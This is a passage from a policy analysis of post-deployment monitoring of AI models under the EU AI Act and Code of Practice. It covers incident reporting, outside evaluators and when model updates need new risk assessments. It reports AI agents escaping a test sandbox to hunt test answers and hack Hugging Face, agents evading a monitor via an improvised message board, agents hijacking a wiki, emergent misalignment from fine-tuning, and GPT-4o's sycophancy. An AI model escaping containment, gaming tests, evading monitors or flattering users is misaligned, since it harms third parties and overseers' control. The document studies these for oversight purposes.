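Attackers also spread their work across services. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), they typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different stages. The company's October 2025 report describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for what appeared to be other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts, but the videos were on another service.

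The developer can monitor even less of what business customers with zero retention agreements do, because reviewers can't look back over those customers' requests for a pattern. Rao and colleagues note that even where records exist, the developer's privacy commitments to business customers may prevent it from sharing the records with anyone else.

The developer also knows little about the people who use its customers' products. A software firm may send thousands of requests from a single account without revealing whether they come from doctors or children, and the same answer could be harmless for one group and dangerous for the other. The firm would have to do that part of the monitoring itself and tell the developer what it learns.

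These gaps weaken the argument from scale but don't refute it. The hospital could not have found the 40 accounts, and the police would probably have needed weeks to get the account details. The developer was best placed to stop the campaign early, though it could not easily find out what harm the campaign had done.

### Reasons not to look hard

A developer that finds a serious incident has to report it, may lose customers, and creates evidence that somebody could use in court. An incident it never finds has no immediate consequences for it. The Code's deadlines also start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that barely looks for incidents will seldom be late. New York's test of reasonable belief only partly solves this, because the developer still has to learn the facts before the deadline starts.

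Experts at NIST's workshops had similar worries about weak incentives to report incidents and competition that rewards companies for moving fast. Some suspected that developers wouldn't pay for monitoring unless customers wanted it. Paying managers a bonus for a low incident count is also risky, because some of them will find reasons to classify serious incidents as ordinary misuse.

Developers have their own reasons to monitor their models. Abusers pay with stolen cards, a scandal can cost more than a monitoring team, and a company can't fix a fault it doesn't know about. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish cases voluntarily. The Code also requires signatories to monitor, so a signatory that deliberately avoided monitoring would be in breach even if it met every reporting deadline.

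A signatory can satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility partly by giving risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. This separation is useful because the executive won't have to delay their own launch when the monitoring team finds a problem. But they still work for a company that wants to launch, which is the strongest reason to let someone outside the company check the results.

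### What to track

A developer could cover most of what matters with eight measurements. The ratings in the table are rough judgments, based on the difficulties above.

| What to track | How to measure it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Versions, tools and safeguards in service | The developer's own settings and release records | Good |
| Share of use that the developer can review | Compare logged use with billed use | Good |
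| Capabilities in real use | Repeat fixed tests; look for tasks beyond the pre-release results | Fair, until the tests become outdated |
| Safeguard failures | Random samples and bug bounties | Fair for common failures, poor for rare ones |
| Confirmed misuse, by type | Classifiers, then human review | Good as a count, poor as a rate |
| Serious incidents and near misses | Reports from users, customers, the press and the police | Poor, because it depends on who reports |
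| Deception of users or the developer | Chains of thought; comparison of tests with real use | No reliable measure |
| Small harms to many people | Surveys and outside research | No reliable measure |

The share of use that the developer can review should be published next to every other figure. A company that finds 100 cases of misuse after reviewing a tenth of its traffic may have a bigger problem than one that finds 300 after reviewing everything. Calculating the share is mostly simple accounting, and publishing it reveals nothing about any individual user.

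Developers could also estimate how much misuse their classifier misses by having reviewers read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. If reviewers read 10,000 of these and find two cases of misuse, the best estimate for 100 million such conversations is about 20,000 missed cases. Because the estimate rests on only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 72,000. Even with that wide range, the public would learn more about the classifier from this estimate than from the number of banned accounts. This method doesn't work for customers whose conversations the developer can't read.

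Small harms to many people are the hardest to track because they may never produce an incident. Rao and colleagues quote incident researchers on harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". If a chatbot made a million people slightly worse at recognising a scam, each conversation would look normal and no victim would think to blame the chatbot. To detect the harm, the developer would have to compare people who use the chatbot with similar people who don't, but its logs cover only users.

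## Monitoring and checking by outsiders

A health ministry or a statistics office could make that comparison, because it can survey people who have never used a chatbot. Better data is one argument for involving outsiders. Another is that developers are assessing their own work if they write the records, run the monitoring and decide what counts as an incident. People who make this argument want regulators, independent evaluators and injured people to be able to gather evidence themselves, or at least to check the developers' evidence.

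### Linking use to harm

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should lead this monitoring because no single party has all the evidence. Hosts know how much each industry uses a model, and the companies that build applications know what people do with them. Evidence of harm mostly comes from other sources, such as incident reports, surveys and employment figures. A government could collect and link all of this.

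Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of wrong dosage advice from hospitals and 10 from pharmacies in one year. If hosts report that hospitals sent eight million requests that year and pharmacies one million, the rates are 5 reports per million requests for hospitals and 10 per million for pharmacies. Pharmacies have the higher rate despite fewer reports, so the regulator should probably look at them first, after checking that pharmacists aren't simply more diligent about reporting.

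Stein and colleagues list data that governments could start requesting, including model use by industry and region, how often applications let a model use tools, and how many requests and accounts a developer has blocked. They acknowledge that asking for this data could give developers another reason not to look hard for misuse. They also acknowledge that people who agree to share their chats are not typical users.

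The evidence cited that this would work comes from other industries. Independent accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in hospitals works best when each report leads to a standard corrective step, so a government should expect little benefit from collecting reports without acting on them.

Later work has mostly been about how to design incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that earlier proposals had conflicting designs and goals, and that nobody had worked out comprehensively which design suits which situation. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. No government seems to have built the linked system, so the central claim remains untested.

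Stein and colleagues expected voluntary cooperation to depend on goodwill, so that governments would learn most about the companies most willing to talk. This warning has held up. In May 2026, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic had not done the same for its Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would "ensure to receive" access if needed once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

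### Free access for evaluators

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice already commits signatories to giving "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its chains of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5). Evaluators need the version with few safeguards because testing the public one mainly measures how well the filters work, and shows much less about how dangerous the model would be if somebody got past them.

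The measure also bars signatories from suing evaluators or cutting off their access because of their tests or what they publish, provided the evaluators follow some basic rules. For example, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to threaten the company. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws, but that procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

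This protection is useful because a researcher who breaks a company's terms of service to test its model could otherwise lose an account or face a lawsuit. The access does not extend to logs of real use, and it is less secure. The Code sets no number of evaluators and lets the signatory write the selection criteria, and a model can be exempt if it is similarly safe to one already assessed. Meta has not signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

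### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The incident was an early test of whether the authorities learn about such incidents in time, and from whom.

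One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on sale earlier that month, according to DW, and was available in Europe. The other was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. Both ran with weaker refusals than normal and without the filters used on the public service. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which is close to the sealed archive that investigators of old models would want.

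Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. It still didn't know whose model was involved when it told the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own on 21 July, about a week later.

OpenAI says its security team found the unusual activity internally, but its monitoring seems to have worked badly before that. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a conference talk in which two OpenAI employees described agents sharing results with each other on an improvised message board. The monitoring system meant to catch such behaviour missed it, and staff noticed roughly two months later because of an unrelated outage.

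Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Chinese business news site Yicai reported his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each privately told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

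That article is anonymous, so the timing is uncertain, but there is better evidence that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office at some point. Benifei was probably wrong if he meant that nobody in Brussels knew, but he was right that Parliament and the public depended on OpenAI's own announcement. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* similarly argues that a report from the party at fault "is not verification". A second account exists only because Hugging Face kept and examined its own records.

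Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Küsters thinks it probably falls outside the reporting duty because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Küsters compares this unfavourably with aviation, where independent investigators also cover test flights. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report the incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

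Bastians and Herbosch seem to have the better argument on this incident. The Code counts a model with different safeguards as a version of the same model, so GPT-5.6 Sol with weakened safeguards was arguably a version of a product on sale. The case for a duty to report would be much weaker if the prototype had acted alone. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to clarify the exemption.

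OpenAI then let outsiders look at the evidence. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they point out. But they concentrated on the agents' behaviour during a single week in July, so their visit was no substitute for a full accident investigation.

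Other incidents became known only because outside researchers found them. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly as messages to one another. Researchers also reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI responded that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

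A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. Accounts of the wiki case conflict. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not reported it either, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed a report but refused to say when it arrived. In both cases, a few curious researchers were more useful to the public than OpenAI's own monitoring.

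### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence. First, under Article 91, the office can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance. The Commission can fine a developer that sends incomplete or misleading answers.

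If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 allows the office to test the model and demand the access it needs. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The office has also opened three channels for tips, as 高 explains. Anyone can use the first to complain about a suspected breach of the rules the office enforces. The second is for downstream developers. A software firm might use it if a model's developer refuses to supply the documentation the firm needs. The third is a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with a model's developer.

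The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable, because the other channels depend on people who can see only the finished product, while employees know things that no regulator would think to request. For example, an engineer might know that managers saw a worrying test result and left it out of the risk report.

### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, found the document less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler thinks the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

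The European Commission asked AI developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies, but said the Commission had sent no request to some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

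The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A developer that publishes a record can therefore avoid a formal request for it.

The Commission cannot fine a developer for ignoring a simple request until it has sent a second, binding one. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, apparently on the same subjects as in August. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

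These requests only partly test record keeping, because most of the reported questions are about current practice, and a developer could answer them by writing a new description. Old records matter when the office wants to check the answer. If a company says it has monitored its agents closely since spring, dated alerts and safety meeting minutes would show whether it did. The Code lets signatories leave much of this material scattered until the office asks for it, so a badly organised company may struggle to find it.

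It is also too early to judge whether ten years is the right retention period, because the first requests came three weeks after the powers began and concerned events of the same summer. A developer's logs may matter more than its technical file for such recent incidents, but a developer that keeps ordinary logs for 30 days would have deleted the logs from May before the requests arrived.

### Assessors inside the companies

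Two developers have since invited outsiders in for longer periods. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
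| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Anthropic gives one organisation, METR, deeper access, while OpenAI brings in more organisations with different skills. METR's formal position appears stronger than that of OpenAI's assessors, who may not be free to follow a lead outside their agreed scope. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

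Even a narrow right to redact can let a developer withhold much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. In its November 2026 assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers could not check much of the basis for METR's conclusion. METR still showed some independence by saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

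METR's assessors are at Anthropic because the company invited them. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks, which is too generous because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't end their visit. The arrangement would be closer to bank supervision if the assessors could pass unredacted findings to the AI Office.

### What the public can see

People without access to a company or a regulator have to rely on what others publish, such as public incident databases, which collect cases mainly from the news. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in one such database, with an AI-generated summary. It classifies the Hugging Face break-in as an incident because the break-in compromised real infrastructure, and notes that no customer data was stolen.

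Databases like this help researchers find patterns and give regulators a starting point that requires few resources, as Stein and colleagues suggest. But they can list only what someone has disclosed. The entry names OpenAI and is dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement. The German wiki was in use for two months without appearing in the news.

Developers publish little about what happens after release. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The subjects companies disclosed least about included training data, computing power, and the use and impact of models after release.

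The scores before and after the fall are not directly comparable, because the researchers added new indicators, including some on monitoring and usage data, and rated several companies for the first time. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by describing poor monitoring honestly. Still, IBM's score suggests that companies withhold most of this information by choice.

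### Confidentiality, security and duplicated work

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some information from outsiders. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that usage figures broken down by industry would show competitors where the demand is. But a regulator can receive detailed figures and publish only totals. Britain's statistics office already gets combined data from payment companies in this way. Complete secrecy also has drawbacks, and the same paper cites medicines regulation, where confidentiality brought commercial interests into conflict with public safety.

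A good minimum for redacted reports would be a statement of whether the missing material affects the conclusions, like the one METR published after its visit to OpenAI. Regulators should be able to see the material. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a good reason to keep evidence out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from the AI Office, which has a legal duty to protect trade secrets.

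Security is the stronger objection to outside access. Each additional person who can use a model without its safeguards might misuse it or lose a password. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises or through a monitored connection, without holding the weights. The AI Office should do the same where it can, because a government server with confidential files from every large developer would be an attractive target for attackers.

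A large developer may have to describe the same safety test to the AI Office, three American states, an auditor and its embedded assessors, each in a different format. Developers can fairly complain about the duplicated paperwork, but it is a weak argument against outside checks, because most of the work is in running the test and recording it properly, which the developer does only once. Regulators could agree on a common format, and the AI Office could accept an embedded assessor's full report as part of a developer's answer.

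### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares, but only 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to the European Parliament's summary, the recent amendments to the AI Act also commit the Commission to giving the office adequate resources, though "adequate" is open to interpretation.

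The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies, or roughly one for each member of the compliance team. Investigations take longer. METR's inquiry at OpenAI needed three people on site for up to six days, or at most 18 working days. If preparation and writing took four times as long as the visit, each inquiry would take about 90 working days. A safety team of 38 has about 8,400 working days a year, so 40 such inquiries would take up more than two-fifths of its time. Forty is plausible, since METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

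METR proposes that companies log all such incidents and investigate only the most serious in depth. The AI Office will probably have to be selective too. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The office can also appoint outside experts to test models, which would help it obtain skills that are scarce in government. However, some of the best-qualified experts already work inside the companies as invited assessors.

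With its current staff, the office can probably read the main developers' risk reports, follow up on a handful of incidents and test a few models a year. It could not review logs routinely or check every update. Most of the time it will have to rely on developers, whistleblowers and outside researchers to tell it what to investigate.

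## Which changes make an old risk assessment out of date

Developers update their models far more often than the AI Office could check, so there has to be a rule for identifying the updates that matter. After a change, a developer might have to amend the model's technical file, reassess its risks, or do neither. Amending the file only means adding a few sentences and a date. A full reassessment takes a lot of testing, and a developer that had to repeat it after every small repair would probably make fewer repairs.

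There are three main ways to decide whether a change makes an old risk assessment out of date. The European Commission counts the computing power used to make the change. Under the Code of Practice, the test is whether the developer's reasons for calling the risks acceptable still hold. Two researchers, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, would measure how much the model's behaviour has changed.

### Counting training compute

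The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a developer's own changes to a model differently from changes made by others. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run and that everything the developer does to it afterwards is part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

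This avoids repeated arguments about when a changed model counts as a new one, since developers constantly merge, compress and retrain their models. But it doesn't help developers decide which changes call for a new assessment.

The Commission uses compute for a different purpose, to decide when a downstream developer that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a provider. The basic test is whether the modified model differs significantly from the original in its range of tasks, its abilities or its systemic risk. As an "indicative criterion" for that test, the developer normally becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

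The Commission made the threshold relative because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the number of parameters, so reaching the threshold takes about a third as much data as the original training used. If a developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a downstream firm would need about 5 trillion more, and hardly any firm has that much text. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may qualify now and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

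A downstream developer that doesn't know how much compute the original training took, and can't estimate it, uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for the rest. For large models, this fallback can be lower than the threshold based on the actual figure. A firm that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 is below the threshold of 10^25 if it knows the original figure. If the original developer keeps that figure secret and the firm can't estimate it, the firm is above the fallback of about 3.3 × 10^24 and becomes a provider.

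According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Commission's stricter draft would have set the threshold at around 3 × 10^21 operations, whatever the size of the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the final threshold is more than 3,000 times higher.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the threshold since. In May 2026, its web page for the guidelines, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the July 2025 version. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. The review probably concerns the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, which the Commission can change by secondary legislation. Raising it would also raise the fallback threshold for downstream developers.

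### What a small fine-tune can change

For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fine-tune of 10^21 operations is one ten-thousandth of the threshold, but it is still substantial training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it is enough to fine-tune a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion tokens, or more than a billion words.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody is trying to remove them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on ordinary public collections of instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had another AI model grade the replies. After training on one of these collections, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave seriously harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests, up from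 about 5%. For the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2, the share rose from under 1% to about 16%.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that bad behaviour can also spread from one narrow task to unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not disclose them. On eight questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should rule over people. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class, so the code alone was not the cause. The effect was weaker in the open-weight models the team tested.

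If those 6,000 examples averaged 300 tokens, the training set contained 1.8 million tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold would be 5 trillion, almost three million times as many.

Neither study shows how often commercial fine-tunes make a model less safe. Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because those questions brought out the behaviour, and developers have since replaced all the models tested. Many fine-tunes probably do no harm. But the results are strong evidence against using compute to measure how much a model's safety has changed.

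In the Commission's defence, the threshold was meant to decide who has to do a provider's paperwork. A rule that covered every fine-tune would burden a huge number of small firms, most of which have done nothing risky. The guidelines are also not binding, and their basic test allows a small fine-tune to count as significant if it clearly changes a systemic risk. Firms may miss this, however, because the Commission's FAQ describes the exceptional cases as "specifically" those above one third.

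A firm below the threshold may have other duties if its finished product is a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. A substantial modification to such a system can require a new conformity assessment, according to the European Commission's Q&A page on the AI Act. This rule is easier to apply to a product with one stated purpose than to a general-purpose model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine.

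Customers often fine-tune a model through the developer's API without holding the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may matter in deciding who made the modification. The developer might then be responsible for its customers' fine-tunes. This seems fair, since the developer can test each one before deploying it.

### When the justification no longer holds

Measure 7.6 of the Code's safety chapter has no compute threshold. Signatories write a risk report on each model with systemic risk, including a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The measure, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives five examples of such grounds:

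- a condition that the developer listed in advance has come true
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through more post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- outside developments suggest that the assessment is materially wrong, for example because much better tests now exist

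The advance list is the best part of this design. The original report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If one of them later occurs, the developer will find it hard to argue that the change is immaterial.

The measure also covers assessments that become outdated while the model stays the same. A compute threshold can't detect these cases because they involve no new training. If evaluators discovered in 2027 that a simple change in how they set up a test doubled a model's score on a hacking task, every earlier result from that test would be in doubt, including results for models that hadn't changed since release.

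If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the full assessment and the report before it puts the changed model on the market. If something else makes an update necessary, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the cause. The AI Office then gets access to the updated report within five business days. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it provides an interim report without delay.

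A full assessment means identifying the risks again, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and adding safeguards if they aren't. The developer doesn't need to repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, the Code's signatories run lighter automated tests at points they choose, which may depend on time, training compute, new users or new tools.

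Signatories also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model counts, for every risk, as similarly safe to or safer than a model already assessed.

The exceptions are mostly sensible, but they leave some gaps. An unchanged model can skip the regular update even if a million new customers have started using it for medical advice. The developer would still have to act if it recognised that the new use undermined its justification, but it would not have to check for this on a fixed schedule. A model also leaves the six-month cycle when it is no longer among the developer's most capable, although businesses may keep using it for years.

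The bigger weakness is that the developer decides whether a change is material. The Code doesn't define how many points a test score must move for a change to count as material. A company under pressure to ship has a strong incentive to conclude that its new version is much like the last one, and it may sincerely believe this if its tests look good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this kind of mistake three months before the final Code came out. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

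The update was fairly routine, since OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

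OpenAI did test the update before release:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No problem reported | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Approval is a poor measure of whether a model flatters people |
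| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |

The user trial was especially weak evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause the problem. A model that has learned to please its raters will do well when more users rate it. OpenAI followed the numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

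Monitoring after release caught a fault that every formal check had missed. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in full service for three or four days.

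Outsiders had little information about the change. OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and did not proactively announce it, and later admitted that its release notes had too little information. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt before and after the rollback, and compared the two versions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the magazine it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

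A test based on compute would not have caught this update. Because the update came from the developer, the Commission's guidelines treated the result as the same model, however much training was involved. Measure 7.6 fits the case better on paper, since it lists further post-training as an example and covers changes in propensities. But the duty applies only if there are reasonable grounds for concern, and most of OpenAI's evidence was reassuring. The company could have argued that a few testers' impressions were not enough. It is also unclear whether flattery would have counted towards a systemic risk.

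OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These are good changes, but the sycophancy tests will detect only sycophancy. Taking testers' doubts seriously is more useful against faults that nobody has thought to measure.

### Measuring disclosure and behaviour

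Outsiders could judge updates better if they knew which version of a model they were using and which version the developer had tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scores companies on how far they make this possible. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI.

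The scorecard has 29 questions for developers, covering version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. Four more questions apply only to hosts. One researcher scored every company from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence in more than 270 entries. Archived web pages filled some gaps. The other researcher checked whether the evidence justified the scores. Whenever all nine developers scored zero on a question, the researchers searched again for a counterexample.

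The mean score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere had 22 points but a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because two of the questions did not apply to Cohere.

| What outsiders can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the API | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Published safety scores | 7 of 9 |
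| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most developers publish a good deal about safety, but outsiders can't confirm that the published results describe the model they are using. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't link the two sets of names. A customer who finds that the model answers a dangerous question can't tell whether the evaluators missed the problem or tested a different version.

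Anthropic was the one partial exception. It names fixed snapshots, and it says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate risk, but those scores don't describe the released model alone. Customers also have to trust that the API is running the snapshot Anthropic names.

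Aliases make the problem worse. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used, so a regulator who tests the chatbot can't be sure business customers have the same model.

Hosts can alter a model too, for example by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization) to save memory. Only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model. Replicate gives every deployment an identifier computed from its contents, so an evaluator who records it can later check whether the deployment has changed. Each practice is already in use at one company, so technical difficulty is a poor reason for other hosts not to adopt it.

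Independent testing could make up for some of this, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

Only one person scored the companies in the study, so we don't know whether a second rater would agree. The study measures public disclosure, so a company with excellent internal records could still score badly. Restricted access to Meta's API during part of the study may have lowered Meta's score. The paper is also inconsistent about how many developers document behaviour changes to existing versions, giving both three and four. These limits don't affect the main finding much, because a second rater would be unlikely to raise a score from zero to seven out of nine.

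A more important limit is that the researchers found no case of a developer secretly changing a fixed snapshot. They found that a model can change while its name stays the same, and that outsiders cannot rule out other changes. It is still unknown how often developers secretly alter snapshots they have promised not to change.

### Three behavioural triggers

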